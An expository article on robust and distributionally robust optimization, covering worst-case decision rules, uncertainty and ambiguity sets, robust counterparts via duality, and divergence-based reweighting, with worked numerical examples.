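# Robust and distributionally robust optimization as frameworks for worst-case objectives

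## The min-max problem and what can be varied in it

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for decisions whose results depend on something the decision-maker does not know. It seeks the decision whose worst outcome, over a stated set of possibilities, is least bad. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) seeks the decision whose worst average result, over a stated set of probability distributions, is least bad. Both have roots in statistics, operations research and control engineering. Researchers now also use them to train AI systems that must work in conditions that differ from those in training.

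### Three problems

A decision-maker chooses $x$ from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of permitted decisions, such as the amounts of stock a shop may order. The choice is made without knowing the value of an uncertain quantity $z$, such as next week's demand. The loss $\ell(x,z)$ measures how badly decision $x$ turns out for a given $z$. If someone can assign probabilities to the possible values of $z$, these form a distribution $P$, and the average loss weighted by them is the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$, where the capital $Z$ marks the quantity as random.

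Training a machine-learning model has this form. The decision is the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The uncertain quantity is the next example the model will be applied to, such as an image with its correct label, and the loss is high when the output is wrong. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on a collection of examples. This is sensible if later examples come from the same distribution as the collection, but often they do not. For example, a hospital may install a model trained on scans from another hospital, which has different machines and patients. Such a mismatch is called distribution shift, and it is one reason to consider more than the average loss.

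Three ways of posing the decision problem differ in what the decision-maker has to supply.

| Problem | Formula | What the decision-maker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic optimization | $\min_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x,Z)]$ | one distribution $P$ |
| Robust optimization | $\min_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \ \max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} \ \ell(x,z)$ | an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Z}$ of values |
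| Distributionally robust optimization | $\min_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x,Z)]$ | an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions |

The last two formulas are min-max problems, which are read from the inside out. The inner maximization finds the member of the set that is worst for a given decision. The outer minimization finds the decision whose worst case is least bad. The inner step is commonly described as the move of an adversary, or of "nature", though most applications involve no actual opponent.

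*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the stochastic problem to work by Beale and by Dantzig in 1955. That problem has two weaknesses. Decision-makers rarely know the distribution exactly, and optimizing against a slightly wrong one tends to produce decisions that look good only because of the errors. Computing the expected loss can also be very hard when there are many uncertain quantities. In 1973 Soyster proposed dropping the probabilities and keeping only a set of values, which eases both difficulties. But every value in the set then counts equally, however implausible, and the resulting decisions can be too cautious to be useful.

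DRO lies between stochastic and robust optimization and includes both as special cases. If the ambiguity set contains a single distribution, the adversary has no choice to make and the problem is the stochastic one. If it contains every distribution on $\mathcal{Z}$, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst value, and the problem is the robust one.

### One table, several answers

Suppose there are three decisions, A, B and C, and two possible states of the world. The table shows each decision's loss and regret in each state, and its expected loss if state 2 has probability 0.1. Regret is the decision's loss minus the lowest attainable loss in the same state, which is 2 in state 1 and 7 in state 2.

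| Decision | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Expected loss | Largest loss | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who minimizes expected loss chooses A. Someone who minimizes the largest loss chooses B, accepting a loss of 4 more in state 1 to save 3 in state 2. Minimax regret, the rule of making the largest regret as small as possible, leads to C. Yet no single probability would justify C on expected loss. If state 2 has probability $p$, the expected losses are $2+8p$ for A, $6+p$ for B and $4+5p$ for C. A beats C whenever $p$ is below 2/3, and B beats C whenever $p$ is above 1/2, so at least one of them beats C at every value of $p$.

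If the decision-maker knows only that $p$ lies in some interval, the adversary always takes the upper end, because all three expected losses rise with $p$. With an interval from 0.1 to 0.5, the worst-case expected losses are 6 for A and 6.5 for both B and C, so DRO leads to A. With an upper end of 0.7, they become 7.6 for A, 6.7 for B and 7.5 for C, so DRO leads to B. The choice switches when the upper end passes 4/7 (about 0.57), even though the underlying losses and the decision rule stay the same.

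### Wald's rule and Savage's regret

Abraham Wald, author of *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), introduced the worst-case rule to statistics. Robbins (1951), reviewing the book, described two options that Wald gave a statistician who does not know which distribution the data come from. If the probability of each candidate distribution is known, the statistician should minimize the average risk. If not, the statistician may treat nature as an opponent and choose the procedure whose largest risk is smallest, an attitude Wald called "perhaps not unreasonable". The mathematics is close to von Neumann's theory of two-person zero-sum games, although Robbins remarked that nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose.

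Robbins doubted that the minimax rule would be of much use, because most statisticians have at least vague ideas about which distributions are likely, and the rule does not use those ideas. He gave the example of estimating a coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, from $N$ tosses, with squared error as the loss. The usual estimate, the observed share of heads, has expected loss $\theta(1-\theta)/N$. The minimax estimate has the constant expected loss $1/[4(1+\sqrt{N})^2]$. For 10,000 tosses, the usual estimate is about 2% worse if the coin is exactly fair, but it is better for any $\theta$ outside roughly 0.43 to 0.57. At $\theta = 0.1$, the minimax estimate has 2.7 times the expected loss of the usual one. A statistician would need to be rather sure that the coin is nearly fair to want the minimax estimate, but the rule selects it whatever the statistician believes.

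Another objection to minimizing the largest loss led to the use of regret. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) describes a person whose ladder may be defective. Replacing it costs 1, while using it brings a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. To minimize the largest loss, the person replaces the ladder. Now suppose a free test is available, but it sometimes passes defective ladders. Relying on it raises the expected loss on a defective ladder above 1, so the person must replace the ladder whatever the test shows, which Savage thought absurd. If the person minimizes the largest expected regret instead, the test can change the decision. Replacing a sound ladder carries a regret of 2, while relying on a test that passes every sound ladder and one defective ladder in ten carries an expected regret of at most 0.9.

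Regret has its own defect, which Savage credits Chernoff with pointing out: adding a decision that nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose the table also included a decision D with losses 12 and 4. None of the rules above would select D with these losses, but it lowers the best attainable loss in state 2 from 7 to 4. The largest regrets of A, B and C become 6, 4 and 5, and the choice moves from C to B. Savage compared this to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have duck instead of chicken. He responded to Chernoff by defending the rule only as a rule of thumb, tolerable when the largest regret it allows is small, as it often is when observations are cheap. The coin example also persuaded him that it could be no more than that, since the best attainable loss there is zero and loss and regret coincide. By the second edition, he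 listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### Acting on a set of distributions

In an early example of minimizing the worst expected loss over many distributions, Herbert Scarf (1958) studied a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gave a reason to think that people actually reason in a similar way. He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. One ball is drawn, and a winning bet pays $100. He asked whether readers would rather bet on red or on black, and whether they would rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow".

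People very often chose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins in either bet of that pair. The worst outcome can't explain the choices either, since each of the four bets may pay nothing, and neither can regret, since the regrets are the same in both pairs. A set of distributions can explain them if people judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. The share of black balls may be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black in the first pair, and 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow" in the second.

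Ellsberg's evidence was informal and consisted of replies to hypothetical questions, though he noted that many people, including Savage, stood by their answers after he showed them the conflict with Savage's axioms. In his account, people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, which is less extreme than considering only the worst case.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, supplied the theory for the pure version. They identified conditions on a person's preferences that are equivalent to ranking options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Three of the conditions are familiar: the person can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two conditions give the ranking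 its worst-case form.

One, certainty-independence, weakens the usual independence axiom of expected utility theory. If a person prefers $f$ to $g$, the preference must survive when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third option whose prospects are the same in every state. The usual axiom requires this for any third option, which rules out a preference for hedging. The other condition, uncertainty aversion, allows such a preference by requiring that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on either black or yellow may have no chance of winning, but using a fair coin to choose between the two colours gives a 1/3 chance, whatever the urn contains.

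Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies these five conditions exactly when there is a utility scale and a closed, convex set of distributions (one that contains its boundary and all averages of its members) such that the person always prefers the option with the higher minimum expected utility over that set. If loss is counted as negative utility, this is DRO. The theorem does not determine how large the set should be, since a person can satisfy all five conditions with a set that contains only one distribution or every distribution.

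### Where likelihood comes in

The usual reply to Robbins's objection relies on that freedom. The decision-maker can take likelihood into account when choosing the set, so a worst-case rule need not ignore it. In the ladder example, suppose an inspection justifies the belief that the chance of a defect is at most 10%. The worst expected loss from using the old ladder is then $0.1\times 10 - 0.9\times 1 = 0.1$, well below the cost of a new one, so the person uses the old ladder. The new ladder becomes the better choice only if the upper limit exceeds 2/11, about 18%. Ellsberg had observed that the set of reasonable distributions gets smaller as samples accumulate, and modern ambiguity sets can be designed to shrink in this way. Kuhn and colleagues describe sets that contain all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data. If, as data accumulate, their distribution approaches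 the true one and the chosen distance shrinks to zero, the DRO problem becomes the stochastic problem under the true distribution.

The reply is good, but the difficulty now lies in choosing the boundary of the set. A distribution just inside the boundary counts as much as the most plausible one, while one just outside doesn't count at all. In the table of A, B and C, raising the upper limit on $p$ from 0.57 to 0.58 changes the decision from A to B, and few people could justify choosing one limit over the other.

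Anyone who proposes a worst-case objective therefore has to say what is uncertain, which may be a single input, a whole distribution, or the loss itself when it is only an estimate of what people want. They also have to set the size of the uncertainty set, using data, the physics of the problem or judgement. Finally, they have to choose between loss and regret, and the examples of the ladder and the added decision D support opposite choices.

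The best choice also depends on what the adversary sees before choosing the state. Savage let the decision-maker randomize, which changes the answer in the table. Choosing A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7 gives an expected regret of 12/7 (about 1.7) in both states, less than C's maximum regret of 2. This advantage holds only if the adversary must fix the state before the draw. An adversary who sees the draw first will choose state 2 against A and state 1 against B, which raises the expected regret to about 3.4 and makes C the best choice again.

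## Uncertainty sets and robust counterparts

Minimizing the largest loss over an uncertainty set means finding the smallest number $t$ for which some decision $x$ satisfies $\ell(x,z)\le t$ for every $z$ in the set. This gives one constraint for each $z$, and even an interval contains infinitely many values, so the constraints cannot be checked one by one. For many sets, however, a problem with finitely many constraints has exactly the same solutions. This problem is the robust counterpart, and its form depends on the shape of the set.

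### Box, ellipsoid and budget

Suppose a company loads a truck with $x_j$ units of good $j$, each unit weighs $a_j$, and the truck can carry $b$. The constraint is $\sum_j a_jx_j\le b$. The company has an estimate $\bar a_j$ of each weight, which may be wrong by up to $d_j$, so $a_j=\bar a_j+d_j\zeta_j$, where $\zeta_j$ is the error as a share of its limit. If the errors $\zeta$ may take any value in a set $\mathcal{Z}$, the constraint holds for all of them exactly when it holds for the worst:

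$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j+\max_{\zeta\in\mathcal{Z}}\sum_j \zeta_jd_jx_j\le b.$$

The second term is a safety margin. For example, a company wants to know how much capacity to reserve for one unit each of 100 goods. Each unit has an estimated weight of 1, with an error of up to 0.1, so the estimated load is 100.

The simplest set is a box, in which each $\zeta_j$ can take any value from $-1$ to 1, whatever the others are. In the worst case, each $\zeta_j$ is 1 or $-1$, matching the sign of $x_j$, so the margin is $\sum_j d_j|x_j|$. Replacing each $|x_j|$ with a new variable $u_j$, where $-u_j\le x_j\le u_j$, gives a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. In the example, the margin is 10 and the company reserves 110. Reserving this much is completely safe, but it means preparing for all 100 estimates to be too low by the full amount at once.

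An ellipsoid excludes such coincidences. The simplest version limits the length of the error vector, $\sqrt{\sum_j\zeta_j^2}\le\Omega$, where $\Omega$ is the radius. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $\sum_j\zeta_jd_jx_j$ is at most the length of $\zeta$ times the length of the vector with entries $d_jx_j$, with equality when the two vectors point the same way. The margin is therefore $\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2x_j^2}$. With a radius of 3, the margin is $3\sqrt{100\times0.01}=3$, and the company reserves 103. The counterpart is a conic quadratic program, which modern algorithms can solve at large sizes.

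In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim proposed a set that keeps the problem linear. Each $\zeta_j$ stays between $-1$ and 1, and the errors share a budget, $\sum_j|\zeta_j|\le\Gamma$. If $\Gamma$ is a whole number, then in the worst case $\Gamma$ of the coefficients are at their limits and the others are at their estimates. A budget of 30 gives a margin of $30\times0.1=3$, so the company again reserves 103.

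Which 30 terms are worst depends on $x$, and there are about $3\times10^{25}$ ways to choose 30 terms from 100. Linear-programming duality makes it unnecessary to list them. For a fixed decision, the margin is the value of a small linear program:

$$\max_s \ \sum_j d_j|x_j|s_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j s_j\le\Gamma,\quad 0\le s_j\le1,$$

where $s_j=|\zeta_j|$ is the part of the budget spent on term $j$. Now put a price $\lambda\ge0$ on each unit of the budget and a price $\mu_j\ge0$ on each limit $s_j\le1$. If $\lambda+\mu_j\ge d_j|x_j|$ for every $j$, then every permitted $s$ satisfies

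$$\sum_j d_j|x_j|s_j\le\sum_j(\lambda+\mu_j)s_j\le\Gamma\lambda+\sum_j\mu_j.$$

Any such prices therefore give an upper bound on the margin, and the duality theorem adds that the lowest of these bounds equals the margin exactly. The robust counterpart is

$$\sum_j\bar a_jx_j+\Gamma\lambda+\sum_j\mu_j\le b,\qquad \lambda+\mu_j\ge d_ju_j,\qquad -u_j\le x_j\le u_j,\qquad \lambda,\mu_j\ge0.$$

The constraints no longer contain the adversary's maximization. We don't need to minimize over the dual variables separately, because if any values satisfy the first inequality, the minimizing values do too. In the example, setting $\lambda=0.1$ and $\mu_j=0$ proves that the margin is at most 3.

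The ellipsoid and the budget need the same margin here because every term has the same error limit. If one term could err by up to 5 and the other 99 by up to 0.05 each, the box would need a margin of 9.95, the budget of 30 would need 6.45, and the ellipsoid would need 15.1. The ellipsoid's margin would be the largest because it allows the large error to reach three times its limit. Intersecting the ellipsoid with the box would lower the margin to about 6.4. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) derive the counterpart for this intersection in *Robust Optimization*.

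### What a margin of 3 guarantees

The smaller reserve is safe enough if the errors are independent. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that, for independent $\zeta_j$ with mean zero and values between $-1$ and 1, and any fixed numbers $c_j$,

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_j c_j\zeta_j>\Omega\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j c_j^2}\Big)\le e^{-\Omega^2/2}.$$

With a radius of 3, the load exceeds 103 with probability at most $e^{-4.5}$, about 1.1%. For independent and symmetric errors in $n$ terms, Bertsimas and Sim give the bound $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$, which is also 1.1% for a budget of $\Gamma = 30$ and $n = 100$. The true probability may be much lower. If each error is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal chance, the load exceeds 103 about 0.09% of the time.

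Every error vector in that last case lies outside both sets. The vector $\zeta$ always has length 10, which puts it outside an ellipsoid of radius 3, and the absolute values of its entries sum to 100, above the limit of 30. The margin works because positive and negative errors largely cancel in the sum, so the set need not contain the errors that actually occur. This cancellation requires many terms. With nine equal terms, an ellipsoid of radius 3 reaches the corners of the box and gives the same margin as the box. With 10,000 terms, its margin is 3% of the box's. Protecting many constraints at once requires only a modestly larger radius. For 410 constraints, a radius of 4.6 keeps the chance of violating any of them below 1%.

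All this fails when the errors are correlated. Suppose the company weighed everything on the same faulty scale, so that all the $\zeta_j$ equal a single number drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$. The load then exceeds 103 whenever that number is above 0.3, which happens 35% of the time. Even weak correlation matters. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the load rises from 1 to 3.3. A margin of three standard deviations is then 9.9, almost as much as the box reserves. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, give an ellipsoid for correlated errors, with margin $\Omega\sqrt{x^\top Vx}$, where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the coefficients. This requires knowing $V$, and the exponential bound still holds if the errors are normally distributed, but not for every correlated distribution.

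### Measured costs of ignoring and including errors

Small errors in the data can make a solution that ignores them badly infeasible. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested 90 problems from NETLIB, a collection of linear programs, some from industry, used to test solvers. They treated a coefficient in an inequality as uncertain if it looked like a measurement, such as 8.598819, and as exact if it was a simple fraction. They left equality constraints unchanged. They solved each problem with the original data, then randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%. In 13 problems, the original solution violated some constraint of the changed problem by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100% in six of these and reached 210,000% in PILOT4.

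For example, one of PILOT4's 410 constraints requires a sum to be at least 23.4. At the optimum, one term is about 104,958 and the others total about $-104{,}935$, so the constraint holds with equality. If the measured coefficients are accurate to 0.1%, the sum can fall by 105, or 4.5 times the required amount. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that random errors of this size violated the constraint half the time, and by more than 150% in 18% of draws.

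Robust solutions avoided this with little loss in the objective, which worsened by less than 1% in every NETLIB problem at 0.1% uncertainty. Box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets gave similar results. In the other 77 problems, the ordinary solution stayed below the 50% threshold. The researchers also had to guess which coefficients were uncertain and by how much, so the study does not establish how often industrial plans fail. But it shows that a solver can, without warning, return an optimum that is useless at the accuracy of its data.

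The shape of the uncertainty set mattered more when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna by choosing weights for 40 rings to suppress sensitivity in unwanted directions. The ordinary design reduced this sensitivity to a level of 0.018 with exact weights, but random errors of 0.1% in the weights raised it to between 97 and 536. A robust design using a box as the uncertainty set had a level of 0.110, and one using an ellipsoid had a level of 0.065. Both kept roughly these levels even with errors of 2%.

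Bertsimas and Sim measured how much value is lost under different uncertainty budgets in a knapsack problem, where the aim is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. They used 200 items and a limit of 4,000. The estimated weights were random whole numbers from 20 to 29, the values ranged from 16 to 77, and each true weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10%.

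| Budget $\Gamma$ | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Value of the chosen items | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5,592 | 0% |
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82.0 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 (the full box) | 0% | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Lowering the risk to 0.57% sacrifices less than a third as much value as removing it altogether. These bounds are sharper than the exponential formula, which gives 3.4% for a budget of 36.8. This low risk again depends on the errors being independent. With that budget, the margin is at most $36.8\times2.9$, or about 107. If the items fill the rest of the knapsack, a scale that reads 3% too low for every item is enough to overload it.

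### Tractable and NP-hard problems

The derivations above worked because the constraint is linear in the errors. The adversary therefore maximizes a linear function over a convex set, and the dual of that problem can replace it. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the robust counterpart of a linear program can be solved in polynomial time for essentially any convex uncertainty set described by inequalities that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

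Constraints that are convex in the errors, such as limits on a sum of squares, are harder. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, and a box in $L$ dimensions has $2^L$ corners. The book's example is a limit on a sum of absolute deviations, $\lVert Px-p\rVert_1\le1$, where errors from a box affect $p$. Even checking whether a given decision is robust can require maximizing a quadratic function over the box. That problem is NP-hard, and so is approximating the maximum to within 4%. Neural network losses are not concave in their inputs either, so they generally have no exact counterpart of this kind.

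The table covers the main cases from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and the later book. Under a semidefinite constraint, a matrix that depends on the decision must have no negative eigenvalues. Engineers use such constraints to guarantee stability.

| Constraint | Short list of scenarios | One ellipsoid | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear program | Conic quadratic program | Linear program |
| Convex quadratic | Tractable | Semidefinite program | NP-hard in general |
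| Semidefinite | Tractable | NP-hard in general | NP-hard in general |

An NP-hard counterpart often has a tractable approximation that accepts only robust decisions but may also reject some robust ones. For a convex quadratic constraint and a box, any decision the approximation rejects fails for some errors in a box $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ times as large. This gap matters little if, as is common, the size of the box was a rough guess. Special structure can also make a counterpart tractable. In the design of a truss, a framework of thin bars, the counterpart for an ellipsoid of possible loads is an ordinary semidefinite program. In an example by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, an ordinary design deformed 17 times as much under a stray load with only 1% of the main load's strength as under the main load itself. The robust design was only 0.24% less rigid under the main load and almost as rigid in the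 worst case.

Integer decisions add a separate difficulty. The knapsack problem, for example, is NP-hard even without uncertainty. Its robust counterpart under a budget uncertainty set is still an integer linear program, so the same software can solve it, but may take a long time.

### Decisions made after some uncertainty resolves

So far, the decision-maker has had to fix everything in advance. An example in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* shows how restrictive that can be. Two nonnegative quantities must satisfy $x_1+x_2=1$, $a_1x_1+x_2\ge1$ and $x_1+a_2x_2\ge1$, where the coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie between 1/2 and 3/2 and always sum to 2. If the coefficients are known before the choice is made, $(1,0)$ works when $a_1\ge1$ and $(0,1)$ works otherwise. But no single pair works for all possible coefficients, because the first inequality forces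 $x_1=0$ when $a_1=1/2$, and the second forces $x_2=0$ when $a_2=1/2$, which contradicts $x_1+x_2=1$.

Many decisions can wait until some of the uncertain data is known, as when a shop places its next order after seeing this month's demand. Adjustable robust optimization replaces such a decision with a rule that gives the decision for each value of the information then available. Searching over all rules is generally intractable, so Ben-Tal and colleagues consider only affine rules, $x_j=q_j+r_j^\top\zeta$, and optimize the coefficients $q_j$ and $r_j$. The shop's next order might then be a fixed amount plus a share of this month's demand. If the coefficients that multiply the adjustable decisions are known, every constraint stays linear in $\zeta$ and duality again gives a finite problem.

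Affine rules can be too rigid, as the small example also shows. Let $a_1=1+t$ and $a_2=1-t$. A valid rule must set $x_1$ to 1 for every positive $t$ and to 0 for every negative $t$, and no affine function of $t$ can do this.

### Sampling the constraints

When the counterpart is NP-hard, or no simple set describes the errors, the decision-maker can sample them. The scenario approach draws $N$ independent values of the uncertain quantities, from a model or from records, and finds the best decision that satisfies the constraints for all of them. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bounded the risk that remains. Let $V$ be the probability that the chosen decision violates the constraints on a new draw. For a convex problem with $d$ decision variables,

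$$\Pr(V>\varepsilon)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The bound holds because at most $d$ of the sampled constraints determine the optimum of such a problem, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. If the trucking company only has to choose its reserve, $d=1$ and the method takes the heaviest of $N$ simulated loads. With 459 draws, the chance that $V$ exceeds 1% is below 1%. If the company also chooses the amounts of the goods, for a total of 100 variables, it needs about 12,500 draws for the same guarantee.

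The bound holds for any distribution, including one with strongly correlated errors, because each sample contains the whole set of errors. It requires only that future errors come from the distribution that produced the samples, so it does not protect against distribution shift. It also does not cover the knapsack problem, because whole-number choices make it non-convex.

### The charge of over-conservatism

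Kuhn and colleagues cite excessive caution as a main reason researchers moved from sets of values to sets of distributions. Budgets address this problem most directly, and the knapsack results support their use where there are many independent errors. Ben-Tal and colleagues also argue that caution is not always a defect. PILOT4 describes a single problem with fixed but imperfectly known data, so it is unclear what a probability distribution over its true coefficients would mean. A person saves for a pension only once and cannot rely on averages over many attempts. Engineers routinely make structural parts 30 to 50% thicker than calculations require, and enlarging an uncertainty set can have a similar effect. But Ben-Tal and colleagues concede that worst-case decisions can be impractically cautious where reliable probabilities exist, as in communications or mass production.

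Ben-Tal and colleagues also propose a globalized robust counterpart, in which the constraints hold inside the set and any violation outside it is at most proportional to the distance from the set. The ellipsoid in the truck example already has this property. If the error vector is one unit longer than the radius of 3, the load exceeds 103 by at most 1.

Data can justify a smaller uncertainty set. If records of past deliveries showed independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, a margin of three standard deviations would be 0.9 instead of 3. The same records could reveal a faulty scale. However, a covariance matrix for 100 goods has 5,050 separate entries, and a company with a few hundred records will estimate many of them badly. The set must then be enlarged to allow for estimation error, which undoes part of the reduction.

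A decision with the best worst case can still have higher losses than necessary in other states. Suppose one decision has losses of 7 and 7 in two states and another has losses of 7 and 2. Both have a largest loss of 7, so a solver that minimizes the largest loss may return either. For linear problems, Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, proposed a second step of choosing, among the decisions with the best worst case, the one with the lowest loss at some point in the interior of the uncertainty set, such as the nominal data. No other decision can then be at least as good throughout the set and better somewhere. If one were, the chosen decision's loss minus the other's would be a linear function that is never negative on the set but is zero at an interior point, so it would have to be zero everywhere on the set. The second step preserves the worst-case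 guarantee, but it can help only when several decisions tie for the best worst case.

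## Ambiguity sets from moments and divergences

The oldest ambiguity sets contain all distributions with given moments, such as the mean and variance. Newer ones contain every distribution close to the recorded data.

### Scarf's order quantity

In Scarf's problem, a seller buys stock at $c$ per unit and sells it at $p$ per unit. Unsold stock is worthless. If the seller orders $q$ units and demand is $D$, the profit is $p\min(D,q)-cq$, which equals $pD-p\max(D-q,0)-cq$. The seller knows that demand has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the only unknown part of the expected profit is the expected shortage, $\mathbb{E}[\max(D-q,0)]$.

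For any number $y$, $\max(y,0)=(|y|+y)/2$, and the mean of $|y|$ is at most the square root of the mean of $y^2$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(D-q,0)]\le\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}-(q-\mu)\Big).$$

The two sides are equal when demand takes only two values, one as far above $q$ as the other is below it. Maximizing the worst-case profit over $q$ gives Scarf's order:

$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right).$$

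Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and the seller buys each unit at 2 and sells it at 10. The order that maximizes worst-case expected profit is then 122.5. In the worst case, demand is 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2, and the expected profit is 680. (If the parameters made the lower demand value negative, the seller would order nothing.) If demand is normally distributed, the best order is 125.2, and ordering 122.5 lowers the expected profit by less than 0.1%.

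Few sellers would believe that demand is always either 85 or 160, and these worst-case values change whenever the order does. Sales records could rule out such a distribution, but the set still includes it because it has the right mean and variance. Estimating the moments from more data does not solve this because, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, the robust problem can differ from the stochastic one even when the set uses the true distribution's exact moments. Conditions on higher moments would exclude more distributions, but they generally make the problem NP-hard.

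### Reweighting the data

Suppose the records for a decision contain five equally likely losses: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Their mean is 4 and their variance is 10. A set based on these two moments allows a loss of 20 or more with probability up to 3.8%. A set based on a divergence instead keeps the five recorded cases and lets the adversary change their weights.

With $n$ cases, each starts with weight $1/n$. If the adversary changes these to $p_1,\dots,p_n$, then $s_i=np_i$ is the factor by which case $i$ gains or loses weight. The $\phi$-divergence between the new weights and the data is

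$$D_\phi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(s_i),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. The ambiguity set, or ball, contains all weights for which $D_\phi$ is at most a radius $r$. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$. For the chi-squared divergence, $\phi(s)=(s-1)^2$.

The adversary maximizes $\frac1n\sum_i s_i\ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss in case $i$, and there are $n$ weights to choose. Duality removes them in the same way as it removed the adversary from a budget uncertainty set. Put a price $\eta$ on the requirement that the $s_i$ average 1, and a price $\lambda\ge0$ on each unit of divergence. For any such prices, the adversary's result is at most

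$$\eta+\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{s\ge0}\big[s(\ell_i-\eta)-\lambda\phi(s)\big].$$

Each case now has its own small maximization, whose value is $\lambda\phi^*\big((\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda\big)$, where $\phi^*(t)=\max_{s\ge0}\,[ts-\phi(s)]$ is the convex conjugate of $\phi$. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case mean if $r>0$ and $\phi$ is continuous at 1:

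$$\max_{D_\phi\le r}\sum_i p_i\ell_i=\min_{\eta,\ \lambda\ge0}\left\{\eta+\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_i\lambda\,\phi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right\}.$$

The decision-maker can therefore minimize jointly over the decision, $\eta$, and $\lambda$. This adds only two variables, however many records there are, and the problem stays convex if the loss is convex in the decision.

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\phi^*(t)=e^t-1$. Solving for $\eta$ leaves

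$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda r+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big),$$

and the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$. The price $\lambda$ acts as a temperature: the lower it is, the more weight goes to the largest losses. At a temperature of 5, the loss of 10 gets a weight of 0.52 and the mean rises to about 6.5. These weights have a divergence of 0.267 from the data, so they are the worst case for a ball of that radius.

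The chi-squared dual simplifies, after a change of variables, to

$$\min_\eta\ \eta+\sqrt{(1+r)\,\frac1n\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)^2}.$$

The weights are proportional to how far each loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$. With a radius of 0.1, the best threshold is $-6$ and the worst-case mean is $-6+\sqrt{1.1\times110}=5$.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, fits the same scheme. Let $\phi(s)$ be zero for $s$ up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite above it. The ball then contains all distributions that multiply no case's weight by more than $1/\alpha$, whatever the radius, and the dual becomes

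$$\min_\eta\ \eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,0).$$

For the worst 40%, the adversary can raise each probability of 0.2 by a factor of at most 2.5, so no weight may exceed $0.2\times2.5=0.5$. It puts 0.5 on each of the two largest losses, for a mean of 7. Some decision rules proposed for advanced AI similarly limit the ratio between the probabilities that a new policy and a trusted one assign to each action.

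| Ambiguity set | Weights on losses 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 4 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.32 | 5 |
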